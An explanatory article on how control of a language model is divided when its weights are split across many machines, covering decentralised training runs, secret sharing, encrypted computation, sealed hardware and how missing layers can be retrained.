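# Who Holds an AI Model That Is Split Across Many Machines

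## How a model is divided among machines, and what holding it means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces its answer one token at a time. Each choice of token depends on the model's weights, a list of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. In training, computers run the model on a large amount of text, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people send the model questions, a stage engineers call inference.

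The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its weights and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. Pluralis-8B, which the startup Pluralis Research trained in May and June 2026, has 8.6 billion weights in 32 layers.

A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. For most models, it is easy to say who holds them. A company keeps the file on machines it owns or rents, or publishes it so that anyone can have a copy. Since the early 2020s a third arrangement has appeared, in which strangers train or run a model together over the internet, each on their own computers. In some of these networks every participant has the whole file, but in others each has only a piece, and it is not obvious that anyone holds the model.

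### Copies and fragments

Engineers spread a model over several machines when one machine is too slow or too small. When one is too slow, the usual remedy is data parallelism. Each participant trains a complete copy of the weights on different text, and the participants periodically pool their corrections to make the copies identical again. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe such a run over ordinary internet connections in *Covenant-72B*. All participants begin a round with the same 72 billion weights and train for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. Each participant's software then calculates how much each weight has changed, keeps the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences, rounds them to two bits each and uploads them. A validator program selects up to 20 of the uploads. Every participant downloads these and applies their average, so the next round starts from identical copies.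 The exchange takes about 70 seconds.

Each participant in that run needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors and split its copy of the model across them. The copy was divided only in a technical sense, because one owner controlled all the processors and could reassemble it at will. Who holds a model depends on how many owners its weights are split among. In data parallelism each copy has one owner, so there are as many holders as participants, and any of them can leave with the whole model.

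A different method is needed when a model doesn't fit on one machine. At two bytes each, 8.6 billion weights take up 17 gigabytes. Training takes far more memory, because the usual method also stores a correction and two running averages for every weight. At four bytes a number, that comes to about 138 gigabytes, including the weights. Pluralis admitted home graphics cards with as little as 24 gigabytes. Pipeline parallelism cuts the model between layers, so that each computer in the network, or node, stores one stage, a block of consecutive layers. The activations travel from stage to stage. In training, the last stage measures the error, and corrections travel back through the stages. Each node adjusts its own weights and doesn't need those held by other nodes.

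The long-standing objection to splitting a model across machines over the internet was the amount of data they would have to exchange. In *Agora*, their report on Pluralis-8B, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of activations at every stage boundary. Sending that much takes several seconds on a 200-megabit line, and training needs an enormous number of such transfers. They therefore constrained the layers so that the part of the activations that varies always lies in a small set of shared directions. A node can then send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the receiving node reconstructs the rest exactly.

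Before that, fragments were rare outside the laboratory. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) cites one demonstration from 2023, in which a pipeline of modest processors trained a model of a billion weights on the assumption that every node was honest. Long, who founded Pluralis, reports in *A Third Path* (2025) that all decentralised training efforts up to March 2025 had given every participant an identical copy of the model. Pluralis aimed to build a network in which "everyone only has shards". Its motive was commercial, because contributors can earn money from a model they trained together only if none of them can take it and serve it more cheaply elsewhere. Splitting the model does not prevent this by itself, since participants may pool their fragments. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a defence that makes fragments from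 different moments incompatible.

### Twenty stages, ten replicas

A model of 60 layers might be cut into 20 stages of three layers each. If only one node stored each stage, the loss of any node would halt the model, and home computers drop out often. Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures in 40 days. Each stage therefore needs several replicas, which are copies stored on different nodes. With ten replicas per stage, the network has places for 200 nodes.

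A question passes through one replica of each of the 20 stages in order, and the last stage outputs one token of the answer. The process then repeats for the next token. Each pass uses only 20 nodes, and with ten replicas per stage there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible routes. In training, the replicas of a stage process different text, which is data parallelism, and their weights diverge unless the replicas regularly synchronize them. In Pluralis-8B, they averaged a twentieth of their weights every 20 steps.

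Anyone who wants the complete model from the nodes needs one node in every stage. Twenty well-chosen places, a tenth of the network, are enough, but even 190 places are too few if they fill only 19 stages. Someone who receives 20 places at random has about one chance in 16 million of covering all the stages. With 57 random places, the odds are roughly even. Whether someone can obtain the complete model therefore depends heavily on who assigns the places. In existing networks, that is usually the coordinator, the company or program that admits nodes and gives them work.

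### Distributed and decentralised training

A model can be divided among many machines while one entity keeps control of it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, found that policy discussions often confused distributed training with decentralised training, and proposed keeping the terms separate. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates computers at several distant sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central entity coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors in 2024.

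INTELLECT-1 fits only half of the definition. It had many contributors, but Lidin and colleagues class it among the runs that used a whitelist, so somebody decided who could take part. Kryś and colleagues allow for such mixtures. A network can be centralised in its algorithm, when one server combines everybody's results, or in its operation, when an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors it. Most layouts are centralised in at least one of these ways. In a peer-to-peer network, by contrast, the nodes find one another, share out the work and check it among themselves. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Pluralis-8B, the best-documented run of 2026, did not change that. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

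Neither term specifies whether participants hold whole copies of a model or fragments of it. Many contributors to INTELLECT-1 each held a whole copy, while many contributors to Pluralis-8B held fragments, with one company coordinating them. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of 405 billion weights on 16,384 processors, using pipeline parallelism among other methods, so no single processor held the whole model, though Meta clearly did.

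### Five powers

"Holding" a model covers five abilities, and different people may have them when the model is divided. Reading a model means obtaining all its weights. Running it means getting answers to any questions one chooses, without needing anyone else's consent. Changing it means altering the weights that produce its answers. Stopping it means preventing it from answering anyone, and excluding means keeping other people from using it.

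The smallest sufficient coalition for each power is the fewest parties who could exercise it by acting together. Its size is the number of independent parties, not machines, so a company with a node in every stage is a coalition of one. Counting is harder where one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack.

When one company serves a model from its own machines, it has all five powers by itself. Millions of customers may use the model without possessing it, since none of them receives the weights and each can use it only as long as the company permits. If the company rents the machines instead, their owner can switch them off, which gives the owner some power to stop the model but none to steer it.

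Downloadable weights divide these powers differently. One person can read the model alone and, with the right hardware, run it or change a private copy. Stopping the model or shutting out a newcomer would require everyone who has a copy to cooperate. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model at scale still requires specialised equipment, usually in large data centres, that most people cannot afford. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fills 810 gigabytes, or 34 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so hardly anyone can run it at home.

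BigScience's *Petals* is a volunteer network meant to close this gap. A participant loads some layers of a public model, joins others who serve the remaining layers, and can then use the whole model. The network generates up to six tokens a second with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Petals doesn't train models from scratch, but users can adapt existing ones to their own tasks. Each volunteer's machine holds only a fragment, but anyone can download the complete model. Splitting a model affects who can read it only when no complete copy is available.

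Suppose that 200 different people own the 200 places in the example, that there is no coordinator, and that nobody has saved a copy of the whole model. The smallest sufficient coalitions are as follows.

| Power | One company serves the model | Anyone can download the weights | 20 stages with 10 replicas, 200 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Run | 1 | 1, with enough hardware | 20 |
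| Change | 1 | 1 for a private copy, all copy-holders for every copy | 10 |
| Stop | 1 | all copy-holders | 10 |
| Exclude | 1 | all copy-holders | 10 |

One owner from each stage, working together, can read the whole model. The ten owners of any one stage can together stop it, because no answer can get past a stage that has no working replica. They can also exclude a user by refusing that user's requests, or change the model for everyone by altering their fragment together, though only as far as three of the 60 layers allow. A single owner who tampers with one replica affects roughly one in ten trips through the model. During training, a single owner may do more, because the replicas average their weights and a bad contribution spreads to the other nine unless someone checks for it.

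In general, when a model has *s* stages and *r* replicas of each, reading the model takes *s* parties and stopping the network takes *r*. Adding replicas makes the network harder to stop. It doesn't change the number of parties needed to read the model, but it makes such a group easier to assemble, because more owners hold each piece. Any group that can stop the network includes at least one member of every group that could read the model. Ten owners of the same fragment can therefore keep it from the other 190 by refusing to share it, even if the others are all willing to share theirs.

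Each of these numbers drops to one if a single party has nodes in every stage, keeps a full saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), or controls the software that every node runs.

### What has been built

The first volunteer runs were small and gave everyone a copy of the model. In a 2021 run that Long cites, volunteers trained a language model of 72.5 million weights in 22 days. A standard eight-processor machine would have needed over three months. INTELLECT-1 was more than a hundred times larger. Up to 14 sites, with 112 Nvidia H100 processors between them, trained it at once. Each site had its own copy, and the sites pooled their corrections about every 38 minutes. Clark (2025) reported in the newsletter Import AI that Prime Intellect had followed it with INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model of 32 billion weights that had 18 contributors in April 2025.

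Covenant-72B is the largest of these models with published results. Its training ran without a whitelist on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose own distribution of control is in dispute. A mean of 16.9 participants were counted in each round. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 identifiers on the blockchain over the whole run, and they call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identifier can change owner. But one owner can also have several identifiers, so the number of independent parties could be higher or lower. The number doesn't affect who can read the model, because the developers have released the weights for anyone to download. The model was trained on a little over half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and does about as well on standard tests.

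The runs with fragments come from Pluralis, whose first public run, Node0, lasted just over three weeks in 2025. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports 303 active participants and more than 1,700 graphics cards, over five per participant, so a count of machines would greatly overstate the number of parties. The nodes of different stages advanced at slightly different speeds, so the team had to save each stage's weights by clock time to get fragments that belonged together. They did this partly to move the assembled model into ordinary software for testing and further training, which means somebody was meant to have the whole model.

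| Run | Weights | Text | Contributors | Each contributor had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | up to 14 sites at once, approved in advance | a copy | Lidin and colleagues |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion tokens | 303 participants | a fragment | Snewin |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | at least 70, up to 20 counted per round | a copy | Lidin and colleagues |
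| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 nodes from 176 operators, about 60 at once | a fragment | Avraham and colleagues |

The newest run, Pluralis-13B, dates from September 2026. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists it as a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens. It uses the familiar layout, in which each device holds one stage and each stage is on several devices.

Pluralis-8B is the closest thing so far to the 200-place example. It had seven stages and, once the public had joined, roughly a hundred nodes at a time. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional cluster training a model of similar size. Its training error ended slightly above that of a centrally run reference that used the same compression of activations, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable and unequal nodes but not of the compression.

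*Agora* states in its summary that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This is true of the contributors but not of Pluralis. The software on each contributor node stored one stage, and the programs that carried activations between stages had the layout of the whole network but stored no weights. Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis alone ran the first stage, on eight nodes, and the last, on 16. It also kept four nodes in every middle stage, and its nodes saved checkpoints every 500 steps. Because it had nodes in all seven stages, Pluralis could read the whole model without any other party.

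The contributors supplied more than half of the nodes, but even together they could not have assembled the model. They held 20 of the 32 layers and lacked the first six, the last six, and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. They also could not have stopped the training run. Pluralis had trained the model on its own machines for the first 5,000 steps, before the run opened to the public. If every contributor had left, Pluralis would still have had a working node in every stage, though the network would have been slower.

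## Secret sharing, encrypted computation and sealed hardware

Contributors to Pluralis-8B could not assemble the model, but each stored some of its actual weights, and every fragment a person collects brings them closer to having all of it. Cryptographers can divide a secret more strictly, so that someone with too few pieces learns nothing about it. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* calls this property "all or nothing".

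### Shares that reveal nothing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. Padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's solution needs one number per scientist.

Shamir's secret sharing works because two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. To share a number so that any two people can recover it, a dealer draws a random line that starts at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola instead. In general, *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, so any *k* people can recover the secret. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so values wrap round to zero when they reach it.

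Suppose that the prime is 11 and the secret is 7. The dealer picks the slope 3 at random, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

Ana receives f(1) = 10. Ben receives f(2) = 13, which wraps round to 2, and Carla receives f(3) = 16, which wraps round to 5. Ana and Ben can subtract their shares to find the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from Ana's point is 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Ben and Carla find the same slope, and two steps back from Ben's point is 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Ana's and Carla's shares differ by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

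On her own, Ana knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. She therefore learns nothing about the secret from her share, however fast her computer is.

The same method works for a model if the dealer writes each weight as a whole number and shares it separately. Each participant then has a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry is meaningless on its own.

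### Computing on shares

Participants could run a shared model by combining their shares, but whoever owned the computer that combined them would then have the model. Shamir's own example has the same weakness, because a company's cheque-signing device accepts magnetic cards from any three executives, rebuilds the signature key from them, and destroys the key only after using it. In secure multiparty computation, the participants calculate on their shares and assemble only the final result, without rebuilding the secret.

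Ana, Ben and Carla can add two shared secrets without sending any messages. Suppose the second secret is 2, on the line 2 + 5x, so that they receive 7, 1 and 6. Each adds their two shares, which gives 6, 3 and 0. These are points on a new line that starts at 9, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplying a secret by a number that everyone knows also requires no messages.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If Ana, Ben and Carla multiply their shares, the results lie on a parabola, so two people can no longer recover the answer, and further multiplications would raise the number again. The usual remedy is a Beaver triple, which *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) sets out. Before the calculation, the participants receive shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal the differences d = x −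 a and e = y − b, which give nothing away because *a* and *b* are random. Then

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

and this formula needs only additions and multiplications by known numbers. With x = 7, y = 2, a = 4 and b = 9, *c* is 36, or 3 modulo 11. The participants reveal d = 3 and e = 4, and the formula gives 3 + 27 + 16 + 12 = 58. Modulo 11 that is 3, as is 7 × 2 = 14.

Each such multiplication uses up a triple and takes a round of messages. Participants can do many multiplications in the same round, so the delay depends mostly on how many steps must be done in sequence. In ordinary use, most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. On shares, the most demanding part is the small operations in between, such as comparisons, exponentials and divisions, because each needs several rounds. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a training step built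 from standard operations and found that multiplying the tables accounted for only 9 per cent of the traffic.

That figure is low partly because most of the weights in their system are public, which makes the multiplications local. Work on "secure inference" often aims to hide the user's question but not the model. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), for instance, treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. But *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and counts 49 that protect both the question and the model.

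Secret sharing also loses the memory savings of fragments, because a share of the whole model is at least as large as the model. Xie and colleagues use 64-bit shares. At that size, each participant in a shared Pluralis-8B would store 69 gigabytes, four times the size of the complete model at two bytes per weight.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only someone with the key can read the result. Recent language-model systems use a scheme called CKKS, which handles little beyond addition, multiplication and shifting numbers around, so engineers replace all other functions with polynomials that approximate them. Each multiplication also reduces the number of further multiplications an encrypted number can undergo, and the computer must periodically restore this capacity with a slow operation called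 bootstrapping.

Whether this hides the model depends on what is encrypted and who has the key. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user encrypts a question and keeps the key. The server has all the weights in readable form but handles the question and answer only in encrypted form. The server's owner can therefore read the model without anyone else's help, as in an ordinary service.

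*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the server stores the model in encrypted form because the model's owner doesn't want to reveal it. The server can then do the calculations without learning the weights. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) notes that several parties can share the key and so jointly control how the model is used. Reading the model would take a copy of the encrypted file and enough of these parties to reach the threshold. The server's owner could not read the model, but could still refuse to run it.

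### What it costs to run a language model

In 2018, published figures for the extra computation per multiplication were more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation. Martic and colleagues, writing that year, judged both methods impractical for training large networks and studied plain fragments as a substitute that needs less computation. Researchers have since run models with billions of weights using both methods, and have measured whole models instead of single multiplications.

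Das and colleagues collected published times for producing a single token of output with models of 7 to 13 billion weights, and used them to project times for larger models.

| Method | 7–13 billion weights, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three servers with secret shares (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
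| Two parties, shares and homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, one question at a time (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model of 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token, so protection makes it between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and make different assumptions. SIGMA's times look best partly because they exclude preparation. Before each question, its dealer must supply 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys, and a model of 70 billion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes.

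Homomorphic encryption improved quickly in 2026. In September, Fan and colleagues reported taking 366 seconds to pass a 128-token question through Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same task using a different method, or 25.3 seconds on eight processors. These times cover only reading the question, and generating a long answer would take many more passes.

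Model size has grown less. Among the systems in the review, the largest model run under full protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, excluding a 16.4-billion-weight model that uses only about 2.8 billion weights for each token. One system ran a 70-billion-weight model by encrypting only part of the calculation.

A network of volunteers would face further problems. Das and colleagues put the traffic for a model of 70 billion weights at 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes to send over a 100-megabit line. Most multiparty systems for language models also have only two or three participants. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that going from two parties to five raised the delay in its tests from under a second to several seconds, even for small networks and without counting the time messages spend in transit. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference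 Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests neural networks with up to 63 parties, so larger groups are possible in principle. Nobody has shown that hundreds of home computers could run a large language model this way at a useful speed.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that its owner cannot look into. On an ordinary machine, the owner could read the weights, the questions and the answers from memory. The calculation inside the sealed area uses unencrypted weights, so it runs at nearly full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a machine with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never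 has. The hardware also encrypts the data that passes between the chips.

Anyone sending weights to such a machine needs evidence that it is sealed and runs the right program. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The sender checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and releases the key that unlocks the weights only if both checks pass. Engineers call this procedure attestation.

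Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that a well-configured sealed machine is about 1 to 3 per cent slower than an open one at answering questions and 10 to 13 per cent slower at training. Poor settings can make it 30 or 40 per cent slower at answering questions. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

Sealed machines already work in networks of strangers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network run by Manifold Labs in which anonymous owners rent out their hardware. Manifold prepares an encrypted disk image for each machine and records the fingerprint the machine should produce. If an Intel service confirms the fingerprint, a key service releases the key that decrypts the disk. The machines repeat a similar check about every 72 minutes, and any that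 fail stop receiving work.

If the hardware works as intended, machine owners cannot read the models their machines run. But Patidar and colleagues write that decentralisation "does not eliminate the trust problem: it redistributes it". Anyone who obtained the chip makers' signing keys could make an open computer pass for a sealed one and receive the weights. The design also requires trust in Manifold, which builds the software and decides which fingerprints are acceptable. A program that secretly copied the weights out would pass the check if Manifold had approved it. The smallest sufficient coalition for reading a model may therefore be a single party, even in a network with thousands of machine owners. The owners can still switch off their own machines, which the design does not try to prevent.

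The hardware has not always worked as intended. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), about AMD's version of the technology, cites several attacks from 2025 and 2026. Some used a device inserted between the processor and its memory. Another used only software to extract the secret behind a root key from one generation of AMD's server processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites further attacks on AMD's technology and on Intel's.

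Physical attacks matter more in a volunteer network than in a commercial data centre, because the person who wants to read the weights has the machine at home. Patidar and colleagues assume that an attacker has full physical control of the machine but cannot defeat the hardware's encryption. The company NEAR AI proposes to distribute encrypted weights that only sealed machines can unlock, and to let groups train models together "without trust requirements". The groups would still have to trust the chip maker and whoever approves the code.

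### Who had the model first

Secret sharing limits what the recipients of shares can learn, but not what the dealer knows. In the example with the secret 7, the dealer knew the secret before anyone received a share. Similarly, in *PUMA* (2023), the owner of a language model turns the weights into shares and gives them to three computing parties. None of the parties can read the model alone, but the owner still has the original.

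A model that one company trains and then splits has the same problem. The company could delete its copy, but nobody else can verify that no checkpoint or backup remains. Anyone who copied the weights during training can also read them. Splitting such a model can keep it from the people who run it, which may be all the company wants, but it cannot establish that nobody holds the model.

The participants can avoid this by generating the secret jointly. Each of the three draws a random line and gives every participant one point on it, keeping one for themselves. For example, Ana draws 4 + 2x, Ben 9 + 7x and Carla 5 + 5x. Each then adds up their three points, and they end up with 10, 2 and 5. These are the same shares as before, on the line 7 + 3x. The secret is 7 because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. No dealer knew the secret, and no participant can work it out without another's help.

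Participants can jointly generate an encryption key because any random number will do, but the weights of a useful model have to come from training. Participants could start with jointly generated random weights, but they would then have to do every training step on shares. Xie and colleagues report the first system that fine-tunes a language model entirely on shares. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for the 2019 model RoBERTa-large, and comes within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training. The base model is public, and one party receives the finished adapter.

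Their experiments also show why the protection has to cover the whole process. Earlier systems revealed some intermediate results to the party that supplied the training data. From the results for 32 examples, that party could build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test questions.

Training a large model from scratch on shares is a far bigger job than any of this. It would be easier to use sealed hardware, where a program could create the weights and never release them. No person would then have seen the model, though the chip maker and whoever approved the program would be in much the same position as a dealer.

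Even systems that avoid a dealer for the weights may need one for the Beaver triples. Xie and colleagues assume that this dealer colludes with neither party, because collusion could expose a secret. In the earlier multiplication, the participants revealed d = 3 and the dealer knew that a = 4. If any participant told the dealer d, the dealer could add the two numbers and get the secret, 7.

### When participants collude

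Secret sharing fully protects a model from anyone who holds fewer shares than a set threshold, but anyone who reaches the threshold can rebuild the model. In PUMA, any two of the three computing parties can combine their shares to rebuild all the weights, so a company that secretly ran two of them could read the model by itself. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that participants follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Systems that rely on this assumption don't protect a model from participants who exchange their shares outside the system.

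A high threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes the model easier to block. With *n* participants and a threshold of *k*, any *k* of them can read the model, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent this by withholding their shares. Shamir recognised that such a veto could paralyse a group. With 200 owners and a threshold of 101, it takes 101 owners to read the model and 100 to block it. The network of 20 stages and ten replicas also had 200 owners, but as few as 20 could read the model and as few as ten could block it. Secret sharing would therefore protect much better against both collusion and blocking, if the owners could handle the storage and traffic it requires.

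In both designs, a group that can run the model without outside help can also read it, because its members have enough pieces to rebuild the weights. Sealed hardware, by contrast, can run a model that the hardware's owner cannot read.

Shamir also showed how to protect a secret from someone who steals shares one at a time. The participants replace the line with a new one that starts at the same number. If the new line is 7 + 7x, the shares become 3, 10 and 6. A thief who took Ana's old share, 10, and later takes Ben's new one, also 10, will calculate a slope of zero and wrongly conclude that the secret is 10. Renewal does not stop Ana and Ben from combining shares of the same date. They can do this without the others noticing, and the rebuilt weights are an ordinary file that they can keep using after the shares change.

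## Rebuilding a model from part of its weights or from its answers

A fragment of an ordinary model contains a great deal of information about the whole, unlike a single share in Shamir's scheme, which contains none about the secret. The fragment's layers are already trained, so the replacement layers only have to fit them. Someone with most of a model can therefore put random weights in place of the missing ones and train until the model works again. The network of 20 stages looked safe from anyone who had covered only 19 on the assumption that they had to get the last stage from one of its owners, but they could train a replacement instead.

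### The model completion problem

Martic and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, imagine two people who train a model together. Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest, so neither can train or run the model without the other. Suppose Bob, who also has all the training data, wants to run the model without Alice. The model completion problem is how much training he needs to get the original performance back.

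The hardness of the problem is a ratio:

hardness = training steps needed to complete the model ÷ training steps needed to train it from scratch.

The top line assumes the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 0 means Bob can replace Alice's layer without any work, and a hardness of 1 means his own layers save him no work. The hardness can't be higher than 1, because he could always discard his layers and start again.

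Bob might accept a slightly worse model, so the researchers also measured partial recovery. If an untrained network misclassifies every picture and the trained one misclassifies 40 per cent, recovering 80 per cent of the improvement means reducing the error to 52 per cent. The researchers compared the time this takes with the time the original network took to reach the same error.

They trained five networks, reset one part of each to random values, and retrained. AlexNet and ResNet50 identify objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other three are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA moves around the three-dimensional levels of DeepMind Lab. They ran each experiment three to ten times. The table gives some of the averages for full recovery, using whichever method was faster, retraining the whole network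 or only the reset part.

| Network | Part reset | Weights in that part | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | third layer | 885,120 | 0.40 |
| AlexNet | seventh layer | 16,781,312 | 0.41 |
| ResNet50 | first layer | 9,536 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | a late block | 6,039,552 | 0.37 |
| A3C | first layer | 8,192 | 0.68 |
| A3C | fourth layer | 1,179,648 | 0.34 |
| A3C | output that chooses actions | 9,216 | 0.29 |
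| Rainbow | first layer | 8,192 | 0.71 |
| IMPALA | first layer | 432 | 0.46 |
| IMPALA | last fully connected layer | 3,538,944 | 0.52 |

The amount of training needed to restore a missing part of a model depends little on the part's size. A3C's fourth layer has 93 per cent of the network's weights, but restoring it took only a third of the original training. Restoring the first layer, which has less than 1 per cent of the weights, took two thirds. The output that chooses actions is slightly larger than the first layer and took less than a third. The location and type of the missing part matter more. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so resetting the first layer gives them all unfamiliar input. The share of a model's weights that someone has is therefore a poor guide to how close they are to a working model.

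The A3C results are better evidence for this than the more uniform AlexNet results, because the researchers used the same settings for training and retraining A3C. Almost every part of AlexNet took about 40 per cent of the original training, but that uniformity is probably an artefact of the training timetable. Engineers usually begin training with large adjustments to the weights and switch to smaller ones at fixed times, and the error tends to drop at each switch. For AlexNet, the first switch came after 60,000 batches of pictures in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. At 90 per cent recovery, the hardness was 0.5 for every part in every run, which is exactly the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000.

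ResNet50 is a residual network: each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so if one block produces nonsense, the original signal still passes through with it. Full recovery took only a slightly smaller share of the original training than it did for AlexNet, but ResNet50 regained 80 per cent of its improvement in 1 to 8 per cent of the time it had first needed, compared with 8 to 23 per cent for AlexNet. This is relevant to language models because they are also residual networks.

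Martic and colleagues also conclude that agents are harder to complete than image classifiers. This was true of Rainbow and IMPALA, but the later parts of A3C were about as easy as the classifiers, or easier. One likely reason is that an agent produces its own training data by playing, so a damaged agent plays badly and has to get back to the situations it once learned from. When the researchers let Rainbow retrain with up to a million saved moves from the finished agent, its hardness fell from about 0.7 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

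All these figures are upper bounds, so a high one doesn't show that completing a model takes a lot of training. The true hardness depends on the fastest possible method, and the researchers tried at most four kinds. Restoring A3C's first layer took 94 per cent of the original training when they retrained the whole network, but 68 per cent when they froze the surviving layers. A better method might need far less. An attacker might also have recorded activations while the network was running, which these experiments did not use. On the other hand, the definition gives Bob all the training data, which a real attacker may not have.

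### Missing layers in language models

Recent work on language models rarely measures this ratio. Most researchers who remove or replace layers want to make a model smaller or keep training it after losing some machines. Their results still show how well the remaining layers can make up for missing ones.

*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports the experiments closest to a divided network. When every node of a stage disappears at once, the method replaces the stage's weights with a weighted average of those in the two neighbouring stages and continues training. The replacement takes about 30 seconds. In simulations, a model of 500 million weights that repeatedly lost stages needed about 14,000 training steps to reach a target error, compared with 10,000 for one that lost none. The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost stages more often. After 30,000 steps, its perplexity,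 a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 17.1 instead of 16.1.

Further training turns the averaged weights into a new stage that does the same job as the lost one, but it doesn't recover the lost weights. A replacement can even be a different kind of layer. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *TinyCeNN-LM*, replaced attention layers in small language models with layers of another design. In a 135-million-weight model, they could replace the first three layers with almost no increase in error, but they rejected a replacement for the fourth because its output differed too much from the original's.

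In the network with 200 owners, these results give the ten owners of any one stage less power over the model. If all ten leave during training, or refuse to share their fragment, the others may be able to train a replacement and keep the model, though they would lose time. Averaging needs a surviving neighbour on each side, so it fails when two adjacent stages disappear. The first and last stages have only one neighbour each. To make them replaceable, Blagoev and colleagues had to swap each with its neighbour in half of the training, so that the neighbour learned to do the work of both stages.

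Losing more of a model's weights does more damage. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports scores for language models that lost some of their layers and were then briefly retrained. The scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

| Layers removed | Score with the best choice of layers |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 60.5 |
| 50 per cent | 42.2 |
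| 75 per cent | 12.2 |

When a quarter of the layers were removed, choosing them at random worked about as well as other ways of choosing, but when half were removed, a random choice scored only 20.5. In a network of 20 stages, a quarter of the layers is five stages, so a group with the other 15 might get a damaged but useful model after a little retraining, while the owner of one or two stages would have almost nothing that works. Longer retraining would presumably recover more.

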